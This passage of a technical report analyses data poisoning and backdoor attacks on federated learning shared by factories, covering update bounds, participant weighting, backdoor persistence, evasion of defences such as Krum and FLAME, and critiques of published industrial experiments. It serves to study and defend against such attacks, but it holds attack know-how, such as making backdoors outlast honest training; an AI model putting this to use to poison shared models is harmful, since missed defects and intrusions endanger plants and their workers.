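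The limit is less reassuring after some training. Suppose the model gives the scratched part a 0.9 probability of being defective. The correct label produces an update of +0.2, because the model is nearly right, while the flipped label produces −1.8. The average across the five plants is (4 × 0.2 − 1.8)/5 = −0.2, so one plant with a flipped label outweighs four honest ones. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) describes the same pattern in logistic regression, where poisoned examples produced gradients that were larger than those from clean examples and pointed the opposite way.

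In this simple case, the opposing updates balance when the prediction reaches 0.8, the honest plants' share of the labels. The model would still class the part as defective at a rejection threshold of 0.5, but not at 0.9.

Plants usually take many training steps before sending an update, which allows a larger total change, but the number and size of the steps still limit it. Someone who increases either by altering the training software is no longer just poisoning data.

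A sender that can also edit the measurements has more room. Recording the scratch as 200 mm instead of 2 mm would raise the limit a hundredfold, although a simple range check should catch it. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, describe these restrictions as a series of nested sets:

- A sender that edits the update can send any numbers.
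- One that supplies any data it likes can send only gradients that some data would produce.
- One whose data must look valid, for example with pixel values from 0 to 255, has fewer gradients available.
- One that can change only the labels of existing examples has the fewest.

For models with more than two classes, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, derived a similar limit. They studied softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to K classes, with inputs that are never negative. The gradient from a participant with any number of wrong labels can differ from the honest average by at most

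A = 2 × √K × (length of the average input, for the participant where it is largest)

When participants have equal weights, the combined gradient therefore shifts by at most A times the share of participants that are poisoned. A Byzantine participant can send any update, so the shift it can cause has no such limit.

Peng and colleagues proved the formula only for softmax regression, but the disturbance also stayed bounded when they measured it in small neural networks with one poisoned participant in ten. When each participant had images of only one class, honest gradients differed from their average by almost as much as the poisoned gradient did. In a consortium where each plant makes a different product, the size of a label-flipping plant's update might therefore not reveal the attack.

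### How much of the difference remains in tests

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, compared the two kinds of poisoning on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In both cases the attacker had the same knowledge and could recalculate its attack at every training step. When 1% of the gradients were malicious, accuracy fell to about 10%, no better than guessing.

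Poisoning images was a less reliable attack. With 1% of images poisoned and the simplest training method, stochastic gradient descent, training failed completely in three of four runs under the strongest attack. The attack did not ruin models trained with Adam, a common method that rescales the combined gradient before applying it. Even with 20% of images poisoned, their best accuracy was between 61% and 63%, compared with 67.1% without an attack. But training took 17 to 34 passes over the data to reach its best result, instead of four.

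The difference arises partly because each image in the test consists of only 3,072 numbers, far fewer than the parameters of a typical neural network. Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that data poisoning is less effective overall but can, in the worst case, do as much harm. Their worst case requires the attacker to know the current parameters and supply new images at every step, so it does not apply to an accidental fault such as a camera slipping out of position.

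El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi gave their attacker similar knowledge but allowed it to change only labels. Flipping just 5% of all labels, carefully chosen, reduced accuracy or made training unstable, and did more damage than flipping the same number at random. Honest labelling mistakes would be closer to random flips, unless they happened to affect the most influential examples.

They also distinguished the share of the data the attacker can reach from the share of those labels it changes. An attacker inside one of five equal plants must flip a quarter of that plant's labels to corrupt 5% of all labels. If it could reach the labels at all five, it would need to flip only 5% at each. Wider access can do more damage for the same total number of flips because it gives the attacker more examples to choose from. A contractor who maintains labelling stations at several plants may therefore be a greater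 risk than one who serves a single plant.

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that data poisoning can reproduce any gradient attack in certain personalised systems, where each participant gets its own version of the model. The result requires a guarantee that, with enough data, the system will probably learn an approximately correct model. The limit on a single logistic-regression update still holds, but the result means that a consortium cannot treat a limit for one round as a limit on the final damage.

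### How often a participant takes part

A plant in a cross-silo system takes part in every round. With 10% random sampling, a device has only a 0.001% chance of taking part five rounds running, and would take about 111,000 rounds on average to do so for the first time.

Sampling gives a device more weight in fewer rounds, so its average weight stays the same. If 100 equal devices all take part, each has 1% of the weight in every round. If the server picks ten of them each round, a device has 10% of the weight in about one round in ten, which still averages 1%.

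This makes sampling a good defence against an attack that must continue for several rounds, but a poor one against a single huge update. A device has a 99.5% chance of taking part at least once in 50 rounds, and with plain averaging, a single update can set the model's parameters to any values.

How often an attacker participates also helps to explain an apparent conflict between the 2017 lemma and later tests. Some researchers had taken the lemma to mean that averaging cannot converge with even one compromised participant. Shejwalkar and colleagues dispute this for large cross-device systems. In one of their tests, 0.01% of participants sent altered updates, and accuracy at recognising handwritten characters fell from 83.4% to 73.4%, a serious loss that still left the model far from useless. At that rate, a random sample of 50 participants would include an attacker in only about one round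 in 200. The lemma describes what a participant can do in a round it joins, and a plant joins nearly every round.

### Plants with several layers

Where a plant has its own aggregator, a gateway's weight in the final average is its weight within the plant multiplied by the plant's weight. If each of five equal plants has ten equal gateways, one gateway has a weight of 1/10 × 1/5 = 2%, while a plant's aggregator controls 20%.

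An average of averages is still linear, so the extra layer does not stop a gateway that can send any update. To cancel the round, the gateway would have to send −49, which would make its plant's average (9 × 1 − 49)/10 = −4, the same update a malicious plant would send.

The extra layer does help against flipped labels. A gateway that sends −1 because of a flipped label lowers its plant's average from 1.0 to 0.8 and the final average to 0.96. If every gateway in the plant had the same fault, the final average would be 0.6.

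The table compares different positions when all the other updates are 1.0.

| Position | Weight | Update that cancels the round | Update that reverses it | Average if it sends −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten gateways in one of five plants | 2% | −49 | −99 | 0.96 |
| One of ten devices picked for a round | 10% | −9 | −19 | 0.8 |
| One of five equal plants, or its aggregator | 20% | −4 | −9 | 0.6 |
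| One of two equal plants | 50% | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| A plant that reports 60,000 of 100,000 samples | 60% | −0.67 | −2.33 | −0.2 |

A consortium of two plants is vulnerable because one plant's update can cancel the other's without being unusually large. Label flipping alone could do this early in training. The 2% figure for a gateway looks far safer, although small shifts can add up over many rounds.

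Gateways rarely have equal weights. One that handles 70% of its plant's images would hold 14% of the final average. If the consortium weights every plant equally, the only gateway at a small plant holds that plant's full 20%. Equal plant weights therefore make each machine at a small site more influential, and a small site may be less able to protect it.

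## Following a poisoned update to the factory floor

A poisoned update also affects the rounds after the one in which it arrives. The server adds it to the shared model, every plant downloads the result, and the honest plants start their next round from the shifted model. Training on their own data partly reverses the shift, while the bad participant sends another poisoned update.

### Where the push and the pull balance

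Suppose five equally weighted plants train a model with one parameter, w. Four plants have data that fits best at w = 1, and the fifth has poisoned data that fits best at w = −1. Each plant measures its error with a squared loss, ½(w − c)², where c is its best value. If it takes one training step per round at a learning rate of 0.1, its update is

update = 0.1 × (c − w)

The table starts from a model that has already reached 1 when the fifth plant begins sending bad updates.

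| Round | w at the start | Each honest update | Fifth plant's update | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0 | −0.200 | −0.040 |
| 2 | 0.960 | +0.004 | −0.196 | −0.036 |
| 3 | 0.924 | +0.008 | −0.192 | −0.032 |
| Much later | 0.600 | +0.040 | −0.160 | 0 |

The honest plants' updates get larger as the model moves away from 1. At 0.6, their four updates add up to +0.16, which cancels the fifth plant's −0.16, and the model stays there for as long as the fifth plant continues. A smaller learning rate would delay this but not prevent it. If the fifth plant also multiplied its update by four, the model would settle at 0.

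Once the fifth plant leaves, the gap between the model and 1 shrinks by 10% per round. It halves in about seven rounds and falls from 0.4 to 0.04 in 22. If the plants took five training steps before each upload, the gap would shrink by 41% per round.

This recovery requires honest plants to have correct labels. A plant might train on parts that the model passed, labelling them all as good, and any missed defects would then be mislabelled. Suppose half of each honest plant's labels come from inspectors and half from the model's own decisions. In the example, each honest plant's best value becomes (1 + w)/2, which halves its pull towards 1. The balance drops from 0.6 to 0.33, and after the fifth plant leaves, the gap takes about 14 rounds to halve.

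A bad participant also has to push in a consistent direction. If the fifth plant's best value alternated between −1 and 3, the model would stay within about 0.02 of 1. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) saw this cancellation in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, in a test on handwritten digits with one fake participant for every five genuine ones. One attack did serious damage for nearly 1,000 rounds, during which only about 10% of the parameters in its updates changed direction from one round to the next. That share later rose above 40%, and the model recovered. In a plant, random sensor noise would tend to cancel out too, but swapped label codes push in the same direction every round.

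### How long the damage lasts

Damage from label flipping usually fades once the attackers leave. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) describes tests with 50 participants, five of whom took part in each round. When the attackers left after 75 of 200 rounds, recall for the attacked class soon recovered, and the final model was about as good as one trained without an attack. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) reports a similar recovery after attackers left at round 120.

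Poisoning near the end of training is more harmful because no clean rounds follow it. In the 2020 tests, recall for the attacked class was on average 12 points lower on photographs, and 24 points lower on images of clothing, when the last round included a dishonest participant. A dishonest plant in a cross-silo consortium would normally take part in that round. It might also know when the round was coming, for example if participants' own test results decide when training ends, as in Hegiste's system.

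Early damage can also last. *Critical Learning Periods in Federated Learning* (2021) describes earlier research on centralised training, in which blurred images in the first passes lowered final accuracy no matter how long training continued. A dirty camera lens at the start of a project could have a similar effect, though one plant's blurred images would be only part of the data.

Backdoors can last much longer than the effects of flipped labels. In the one-parameter example, training on any honest plant's data counteracts the shift. With a backdoor, honest plants may have no correctly labelled inputs that contain the trigger, so training on their data does little to remove the backdoor.

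Suppose the model has a second parameter, v. The honest plants' data also fits best at v = 1, but it pulls on v only a hundredth as strongly as on the first parameter. The fifth plant pulls v towards −1 at full strength. As a result, v settles at about −0.92, so one plant in five almost decides its value alone. After that plant leaves, the gap between v and 1 shrinks by 0.1% per round and takes about 690 rounds to halve.

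*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) showed the same effect in a neural network that predicts the next word. Honest updates mostly change a small share of the parameters. An ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50% within 11 rounds of the attack ending, while a backdoor confined to parameters that honest updates rarely changed took 67 rounds to fall that far. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) described a backdoor designed to withstand the honest updates that the attacker expected to follow. Only 100 of 20,000 contributions were malicious, all in the first 500 rounds, but the backdoor still worked 60% of the time at the end of training, compared with 20% for an older method.

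Newer backdoors last longer still. In *SPA* (2025), one backdoor's success rate stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds after a 100-round attack, with no defence in place. The attack tied the trigger to features the model already used for the target class, so honest training was less likely to remove it. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports a backdoor that stayed effective after the attackers left at round 400, despite a server defence against poisoned updates. Older backdoors gradually faded in the same test.

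Unlike accidental faults, these backdoors were designed to last. Most of the tests also used large groups of simulated devices. In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) tested a setup closer to a consortium of plants, in which four organisations took part in every round of training a model to spot incidents in surveillance video. One organisation, which held 38% of the training videos, taught the model to treat incidents in poor light as normal. The trigger was an ordinary condition, much like dim lighting or a particular surface finish on a production line.

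Intermittent attacks lowered overall accuracy by only 1.66% on average, but at their peak the model missed 56.7% of the incidents in poor light. Continuous attacks raised the peak to 77.1% and lowered accuracy by 7.51%, a drop that would be easier to notice. After the intermittent attacks stopped, the share of missed incidents settled below 40% within about 20 rounds, but it still exceeded 25% in an average of 336 of the roughly 900 remaining rounds. Some of those misses may be ordinary errors, since any model will miss some incidents in dark footage.

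In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) tried to use this fading as a defence. In their system, the model's owner randomly picks one trainer at a time to update it. If one trainer in five is malicious and a backdoor needs five malicious steps, the attack would take an average of 25 steps in total when honest steps leave its progress intact, but about 3,900 when each honest step erases it. By also checking 10% of the steps, Seddik and colleagues suppressed the backdoor without reducing the model's normal performance.

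A consortium could not rely on the same protection, because a bad plant that joins every round leaves no series of rounds with only honest participants in which a backdoor could fade. The defence also assumes that attackers do not know when training will end.

### Whether local fine-tuning removes the damage

A plant can fine-tune the shared model, which means training it further on local data to adapt it to the plant's own line. In the one-parameter example, 22 local steps would bring w from 0.6 to within 0.04 of the correct value. The same steps would close only about 2% of the gap for v, because local data barely affects v. Fine-tuning may also do little for a class that the plant rarely sees, since a plant with 50 defective boards has few examples for restoring lost recall.

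In *Lurking in the shadows*, Lyu, Han and colleagues (2024) made 10% of the participants malicious and tested the models after each honest participant had fine-tuned its own copy. On small photographs, five older backdoors worked on 44% to 64% of images with the trigger, so fine-tuning seemed to give some protection. But a new backdoor, designed so that learning the normal task would not erase it, worked on 98.7%.

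Fine-tuning gave less protection on N-BaIoT, a dataset of network traffic from internet-connected devices. Four of the five older backdoors still worked on 86% to 95% of inputs with the trigger. Plants that share an intrusion detection model should therefore not count on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor.

Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, found less benefit from ordinary fine-tuning. Even 50 passes over local data left a backdoor's success rate unchanged, perhaps because each participant had too few clean examples. It worked better for each participant to reset the model's last layer to new starting values and retrain only that layer. This cut the success rate of a backdoor triggered by a small image patch from 76.5% to 6.4% in a small network, and from 89.2% to 39.3% in a larger one. Accuracy rose slightly in both. Retraining the last layer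 without resetting it did not help the larger network.

Participants can also keep some layers local throughout training instead of sharing them. Qin and colleagues tested this with the normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network. In the larger network, four kinds of backdoor then succeeded less than 20% of the time. The protection disappeared when participants had similar data, because their local layers then became similar too.

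*DCInject* (Birhan, Wesego and colleagues, 2026) used the same method, but a simple image patch still succeeded about 95% of the time. It had ten malicious participants out of 100, while Qin and colleagues had only one, which may explain much of the difference. The version Siemens is developing, which keeps some parameters at each plant, may therefore give some protection against backdoors, but probably less between plants with similar production lines.

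A plant can also reduce its exposure by giving the shared model less weight. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, calculated how much weight to give it in a simple case, where each participant estimates an average from its own data. Their formula for the weight on the shared estimate is

λ = V / ((1 + κ)V + D² + κH)

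- V is the uncertainty of the plant's own estimate: its variance multiplied by (1 − 1/h), where h is the number of honest participants.
- D is the distance between the plant's true value and the honest participants' average.
- H is the average squared distance of all honest participants from that average.
- κ measures how far bad participants can mislead the rule that combines the estimates, with 0 meaning not at all.

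With four honest plants, a variance of 1, D² = H = 0.25 and κ = 0.25, the formula gives the shared estimate a weight of 60%. The weight would be 75% if κ were 0. A plant with 16 times as much data should give the shared estimate only about 13%, because its own estimate is already good. The formula minimises an upper limit on the error and requires robust aggregation instead of federated averaging. In a simulation with 150 bad participants out of 600, the best mix halved the error compared with using local data alone.

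### What the error does in a plant

Consider a line that makes 10,000 parts a day, 1% of them defective. Suppose poisoning lowers the inspection model's recall from 95% to 60%, while the model still rejects 1% of good parts.

| Per day | Recall 95% | Recall 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Defective parts caught | 95 | 60 |
| Defective parts missed | 5 | 40 |
| Good parts rejected | 99 | 99 |
| Total rejects | 194 | 159 |
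| Accuracy | 98.96% | 98.61% |
| Defects per million parts passed | about 510 | about 4,060 |

Eight times as many defects get through, but accuracy falls by only 0.35 points. Rejects also fall by 18%, which a manager could mistake for better production. If five such plants use the same model, together they miss 200 defects a day instead of 25.

The number of extra missed defects depends on how often the plant installs a new version. Suppose the bad participant has left and the gap in recall closes by a tenth per round. With daily rounds and installations, the plant would miss 35 extra defects on the first day, then 31.5, then about 28, for a total of 350 over the recovery. With weekly rounds and installations on a line that runs seven days a week, the total would be 2,450. A neural network's recall may not recover this smoothly, and a backdoor could take far longer to fade. A plant that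 installs only the final model keeps whatever errors remain when training ends.

An attack that increases false alarms is easier to notice. If the model rejected 5% of good parts, inspectors would have 495 good parts to clear each day instead of 99. They might start passing rejected parts after a quick glance, which could let real defects through.

In predictive maintenance, the evidence appears much more slowly. A plant with 12 machine failures a year would miss an average of 0.6 of them at 95% recall and 4.8 at 60%, so months could pass before anyone saw a pattern. Each missed warning can mean an unplanned stoppage. False alarms lead technicians to replace sound parts and may lead them to ignore the model.

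In intrusion detection, a missed alarm gives an intruder more time on the control network. An intruder who also poisoned the model can choose which traffic it fails to flag, at every plant that uses it. A false alarm usually just takes up an analyst's time, but if the software blocks suspicious connections automatically, it can cut off a controller, which may stop the line.

### Which safeguards stop the error

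Human inspection catches missed defects only if inspectors look at parts that the model passed. An inspector who rechecks only the rejects can recover good parts but will never see the 40 missed defects. Checking a random sample of passed parts is better, although a small sample takes longer to reveal a problem. In the example, an inspector who checked 100 passed parts a day would have about a one in three chance of finding a defect on any given day at 60% recall, and a one in 20 chance at 95%. The plant would need several days of results to tell a poisoned model from bad luck.

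An end-of-line test checks the finished product, for example by powering up a circuit board. If it caught 80% of the defects that the model missed, eight a day would leave the plant instead of one. The plant would still have spent time and material on the other 32. The test offers less protection if the model misses mainly one type of defect. A weak solder joint may conduct normally in the test and fail after months of vibration, so a targeted attack that makes the model miss weak joints could let them past both checks.

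An interlock stops a machine when a physical condition is unsafe, such as an open guard or excessive pressure. It works regardless of the model's output, as long as it has its own sensor and the model cannot change its limits. It will not stop a defective part from moving along a line that is running safely. If a maintenance model fails to warn of a fault, a temperature cut-out can prevent a fire or a wrecked bearing, but the machine still stops. If the model adjusts machine settings, the interlock blocks dangerous values but allows any setting within its limits, including one that produces scrap.

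Regular servicing also limits the harm from missed maintenance warnings, unless managers have lengthened the service intervals because they trust the model. On the control network, fixed rules about which devices may communicate can block an intruder that the model fails to detect, but not one that uses a permitted connection. A second inspection station adds little protection if it runs the same shared model, because it is likely to miss the same defects.

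## Reading the experiments on industrial data

Most of the worked examples so far have one poisoned plant out of five. An experiment with sensor data from metal 3D printing used the same layout, and its shared model did little better than guessing. In other experiments, on defect images and network traffic, the effect ranged from a slight loss to near-total failure. Much of this variation comes from how researchers set up the tests and measured the damage.

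### One mislabelled factory out of five

*Federated Learning for Defect Detection in Additive Manufacturing* (Ahmmed, Isanaka and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a machine at Missouri University of Science and Technology that builds titanium-alloy parts by melting metal powder with a laser. Each record contains six measurements, such as the size and peak temperature of the pool of molten metal, and one of three labels: Normal, No Powder or No Laser. The team divided the records into five sets with different sizes and class mixes and treated each set as a factory. Every factory trained a logistic regression model, and the server combined the results by weighted averaging.

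Before any attack, factory 1 had the weakest local model, with 45.27% accuracy. Ahmmed and colleagues changed 90% of that factory's Normal labels to No Powder. After that, the shared model's accuracy was 35.07%, compared with 33% for random guessing among three states. A detector that compares the factories' updates flagged factories 1 and 2. Without those two factories, accuracy was 98.05%.

The attack made good prints look faulty, so in production it would cause false alarms. Ahmmed and colleagues are mainly concerned about the opposite error, in which a damaged part passes as good, but they did not test it.

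Factory 2 was honest. Its local model was only 50.33% accurate, while those of factories 3, 4 and 5 reached between 96.48% and 100%. Leaving out factories 1 and 2 therefore removed the flipped labels, but it also removed the two sites with the weakest models. Separating these effects would take four runs:

- all five factories with correct labels
- all five factories, with factory 1 poisoned
- factories 2 to 5 only
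- factories 3 to 5 only

The paper reports the second and the fourth. Without the first, readers cannot tell how much of the gap between 35% and 98% the attack caused, because five honest factories with such different data might also have produced a poor average. The three remaining factories had little to gain from training together, because their local models were already nearly perfect.

The 98.05% accuracy also conflicts with the paper's F1 scores. Ahmmed and colleagues report a macro F1 of 0.8006, which is the plain average over the three states, and a weighted F1 of 0.8010, which counts each state in proportion to how common it is. A wrong prediction affects the scores of two classes, the true one and the predicted one. This sets a lower limit:

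weighted F1 ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

An accuracy of 98.05% and a weighted F1 of 0.80 cannot come from the same predictions. At that accuracy, the weighted F1 must be at least 0.961, and a weighted F1 of 0.80 is only possible if accuracy is about 90% or less.

The difference matters because the F1 score was 0.97 for the Normal state, which leaves an average of only 0.72 for No Powder and No Laser. A model with those scores would recognise the two faults much less reliably than its accuracy suggests.

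One possible explanation is that the accuracy covers only factories 3 to 5, while the F1 scores cover all five. The final accuracies for those three factories were 97.67%, 100% and 100%. Weighted by number of test records, they average 98.05% if factory 3 holds about 84% of the records. In that case the 35.07% and the 98.05% may come from different test data, and the difference between them would be a poor measure of the recovery.

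The paper says in one place that each factory uses 75% of its data for training and 25% for testing, but elsewhere it gives 70% and 30%. The difference is too small to explain the F1 scores, but the inconsistency makes the experiment harder to repeat exactly. The paper also swaps the numerical codes for No Powder and No Laser between sections.

Accuracy stayed the same to four digits across all five rounds, both with factory 1 and without it. Training usually changes the figures slightly from round to round, so the experiment probably shows the effect of a single averaging step. It provides little evidence about how damage builds up or fades.

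### Defect images with the wrong label

*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested a targeted attack on three public image datasets of steel surface defects, power-line faults and material textures. The server drew ten of 20 simulated participants in each round. Eight of the 20 were malicious and sent poisoned updates from round 50 until training ended at round 200.

The malicious participants trained on artificial images that looked like one class but carried the label of another. They aimed to make the model confuse those two classes but otherwise work normally. On average, the final model gave the attackers' chosen label to 83.97% of images from the attacked class. Overall accuracy fell from 94.0% to 85.1%. Three older attacks had success rates 15.57 to 30.8 percentage points lower and reduced accuracy by more than 20 points on average. The paper's abstract wrongly presents 83.97%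 as the improvement over the older attacks.

Liu and colleagues then added defences, trying each on one dataset:

- FLAME, which groups similar updates, limits their size and adds noise, let the attack succeed on 56.5% of the power-line images in the attacked class.
- RLR, which adjusts the learning rate when updates look abnormal, let it succeed on 70% of the steel images.
- Krum, which favours the updates closest to most of the others, let it succeed on 75% of the texture images.

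The older attacks succeeded between 8.7% and 55% of the time in the same tests. These figures don't show which defence is best, because each defence was tested on different images.

Some of these percentages come from very few images. The 56.5% matches 13 out of 23, and one group in the power-line test set, rust on one type of equipment, has exactly 23 images. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 37% and 74%. The texture result probably comes from 20 images, since the test set has 560 images and the dataset has 28 textures.

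None of the three datasets has a class for good parts. The success rate therefore measures how often the model mistakes one fault or texture for another, such as a missing cap for rust. That could send a part to the wrong repair, but an inspection line would still reject it. To pass defective parts as good, an attacker would have to target a different pair of classes, and the success rate could be higher or lower.

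Liu and colleagues argue that even experienced observers would struggle to recognise the artificial images without seeing the labels, but they describe no test with human inspectors. An inspector who saw each image next to its label would recognise them more easily, because the attack depends on labels that don't match the images.

### Fake participants

In an earlier experiment, *SCA*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2022) combined wrong labels with fake identities. They simulated an industrial network of 50 participants, from which the server drew five per round, but they used standard images of clothing and everyday objects instead of readings from industrial devices.

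Each attacker flipped the labels of one class and created fake participants that sent the same poisoned model. With two attackers and no fakes, malicious participants supplied 3% of the models that the server combined. When each attacker added five fakes, their share rose to 22%, close to the 20% of identities that were malicious (12 of 60). The gap was wider in larger attacks. With 20 attackers and 100 fakes, 80% of identities were malicious, but the paper reports that they supplied 66% of the models, so the server may not have chosen participants entirely at random.

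On one of the image tasks, 10 attackers with five fakes each lowered overall accuracy about as much as 20 attackers without fakes. Accuracy on the other classes stayed close to normal, so the attack was hard to see in the overall results.

In a consortium where everyone takes part in every round, registering fake participants would increase a plant's weight in the shared model rather than its chance of being selected. If one of five equally weighted plants registered five extra production lines as separate participants, it would hold six of ten equal shares, unless the consortium had fixed each company's total weight.

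### Attacks on shared intrusion detection

The experiment closest to a plant's control network used real hardware. In *Federated Learning in Adversarial Environments*, Huang, Otal and Canbaz (2024) connected three to five small Nvidia computers to a Raspberry Pi server. The shared model sorted network traffic in DNP3, a protocol common in industrial control systems, into one normal type and ten types of attack.

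Huang and colleagues poisoned one computer's data by giving random wrong labels to 70% of its examples in six of the 11 classes. The attack lowered the shared model's accuracy only slightly from about 70%, and the damage shrank as the number of participants rose from three to five. The researchers tested no defence. The result is only mildly reassuring, because a model that misclassifies three records in ten without any attack would already be of limited use on a control network.

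Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning Under Attack*, also poisoned one participant, but out of ten. They used two public datasets of general network traffic, CIC and UNSW, and corrupted between 1% and 25% of that participant's data. On CIC, the model's accuracy was 96.80% without an attack. With flipped labels, it changed as follows:

- 4.28% when the participant flipped 1% of its labels
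- 96.80% at 3%
- 3.20% at 10%
- 92.04% at 25%

It is hard to see how flipping 1% of one participant's labels, or 0.1% of all labels, could ruin a model that stays accurate when three times as many are flipped. The accuracies of 96.80% and 3.20% add up to exactly 100%, which suggests another explanation. If 96.8% of the test records belonged to one class, a model that always chose that class would score 96.80%, and one that always chose the other would score 3.20%.

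The training details support this reading. A two-class model that gives each class a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.693. The average loss without an attack was 0.6415 on CIC and 0.6801 on UNSW, so the models had apparently learned very little. Nowroozi and colleagues also chose the learning rate at random from a range whose largest value is 99 times its smallest. Small differences between runs could then have pushed nearly all predictions from one class to the other. The results probably reflect poor training more than poisoning.

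Nowroozi and colleagues conclude that label flipping is easy to detect and that altering the most influential measurement is a stealthier attack. The success rates they report for the second attack are within four percentage points of the model's ordinary accuracy. In one case, the success rate is 96.28% and the ordinary accuracy is 96.42%. They appear to have measured success as accuracy on records with that measurement altered. If so, a high success rate could mean that the attack had little effect. The same doubt applies to their defence, which trains the model on randomly chosen features, because they judge it mainly by the lower success rates.

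Three further papers each test a new defence against attacks. *FedSecure* (Alkazaz, 2026) simulated 100 participants with traffic from connected devices. Ten participants took part in each round. Thirty participants were malicious, and each flipped half of its labels. With federated averaging, the F1 score fell from 0.831 to 0.412.

Alkazaz also tested a backdoor that made the model treat any traffic with a chosen trigger as harmless. It worked 91% of the time with federated averaging, while the F1 score on ordinary traffic was still 0.743. A team that monitored only that F1 score would have seen it drop, but would not have known that an intruder could use the trigger to avoid detection.

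FedSecure removes outlying updates and gives more weight to those that agree with the rest. Under label flipping, it kept the F1 score at 0.865, compared with 0.718 for Krum and 0.752 for the trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values before averaging. It also cut the backdoor's success to 12%. In the hardest test, with very uneven data and 40% malicious participants, FedSecure's score fell to 0.70.

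Two details make these figures less certain. One passage describes the results as averages over five runs with different random seeds, but another lists testing with several seeds as future work. The backdoor test's score of 0.743 is also identical to the one Alkazaz reports for federated averaging on much more uneven data with no attack.

Anley, Genovese and colleagues (2025), in *FLIFRA*, found smaller losses. They used three traffic datasets and poisoned 10% to 40% of the participants. As that share rose, the F1 score on CIC-IDS2018 fell from 94.0% to 85.7% with federated averaging and from 98.1% to 94.9% with FLIFRA. The comparison starts at 10%, so it doesn't show how much harm the first poisoned participants did.

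Part of FLIFRA runs on the participants' machines, where it removes unusual training data. An attacker who controls a machine could switch this part off. The other part runs on the server and reduces the weight of participants whose updates lie far from the median. Anley and colleagues tested the server part alone. With 40% of participants poisoned, it scored 92.3%, which is 6.6 points higher than federated averaging, compared with 9.2 points higher for the full system.

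The paper's results include an exception to its claim that FLIFRA consistently did best. On UNSW-NB15 with 40% of participants poisoned, the rival defence WeiDetect scored 93.3% and FLIFRA scored 92.9%. WeiDetect checks updates against trusted data on the server, and a consortium may not have such data.

*Adaptive graph attention-based federated learning for IoT intrusion detection* tested a mixture of flipped labels, backdoors and distorted inputs. On the N-BaIoT traffic data, it reports 89.2% accuracy for federated averaging and 94.0% for its own defence, which weights participants by a trust score. The results table swaps the author credits for federated averaging and another method, ScaleFL. If their results are also swapped, the accuracy for federated averaging is 88.6%.

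### The results side by side

The table shows the main result for each experiment. "Corrupted" gives the share of participants that sent poisoned updates.

| Experiment | Data | Participants | Corrupted | Attack | Result with federated averaging | Defence and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmmed and colleagues | Metal 3D-printing measurements | 5 | 1 of 5 | 90% of Normal labels changed to No Powder | Accuracy 35.07%, with no five-factory run on clean labels | Excluding two factories, one of them honest: accuracy 98.05% |
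| Liu and colleagues | Steel, power-line and texture images | 20, with 10 per round | 40% | Artificial images with another class's label | Attack success 83.97%, accuracy down 8.9 points | FLAME, RLR and Krum: attack success 56.5%, 70% and 75% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Clothing and everyday images | 50, with 5 per round | 4% to 40%, plus fakes | One class mislabelled | Two attackers' share of combined models rises from 3% to 22% with fakes | No defence in the training runs |
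| Huang and colleagues | Industrial-protocol traffic | 3 to 5 | 1 | 70% of labels in six classes randomised | Slightly below the clean accuracy of about 70% | None |
| Nowroozi and colleagues | General network traffic | 10 | 1 of 10 | 1% to 25% of its labels flipped, among other attacks | Accuracy between 3.20% and 96.80%, with no clear pattern | Random feature selection, with an unclear measure of success |
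| Alkazaz | Traffic from connected devices | 100, with 10 per round | 30% | Half of labels flipped, or a backdoor | F1 from 0.831 to 0.412, backdoor success 91% | FedSecure: F1 0.865, backdoor success 12% |
| Anley and colleagues | General and connected-device traffic | At least 100 per round | 10% to 40% | Poisoned training data | F1 from 94.0% to 85.7% on CIC-IDS2018 as the share rises | FLIFRA: F1 from 98.1% to 94.9% |

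### Why the results differ

The share of wrong labels explains little of the loss in accuracy. If the Missouri factories and classes had been equal in size, the attack would have changed 6% of all labels. On the same assumption, Huang and colleagues changed 8% to 13%, yet their model lost little accuracy. In Alkazaz's test the figure was about 15%.

The direction of the errors probably matters more. In the Missouri experiment, every changed label went from Normal to No Powder, so all the wrong examples pushed the model the same way. Huang and colleagues spread their wrong labels at random over the other ten classes, so their effects would partly cancel.

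The models also differ greatly in size. The Missouri model has 21 parameters, with six weights and one constant for each of the three states. A change that makes Normal less likely also makes the other two states more likely, for every record. The deep networks in the image tests have enough parameters to learn a false rule for one class and still handle the others fairly well. A targeted error may therefore be easier to notice in a simple model than in a deep one.

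The scale of the inputs may have made the Missouri result worse. If the factories trained on raw temperatures, the large values would have produced large updates, and a single step could have moved the parameters a long way. The experiment apparently had no later rounds in which updates from honest factories could correct the parameters.

Random selection of participants makes a corrupted share harder to interpret. When 30 of 100 participants are malicious and the server picks ten at random each round, an average round includes three malicious ones. But about one round in 26 includes six or more, which would be about eight of the 200 rounds that Alkazaz ran. A defence that relies on an honest majority can fail in those rounds. In a consortium where everyone takes part in every round, the malicious share would stay at 30%.

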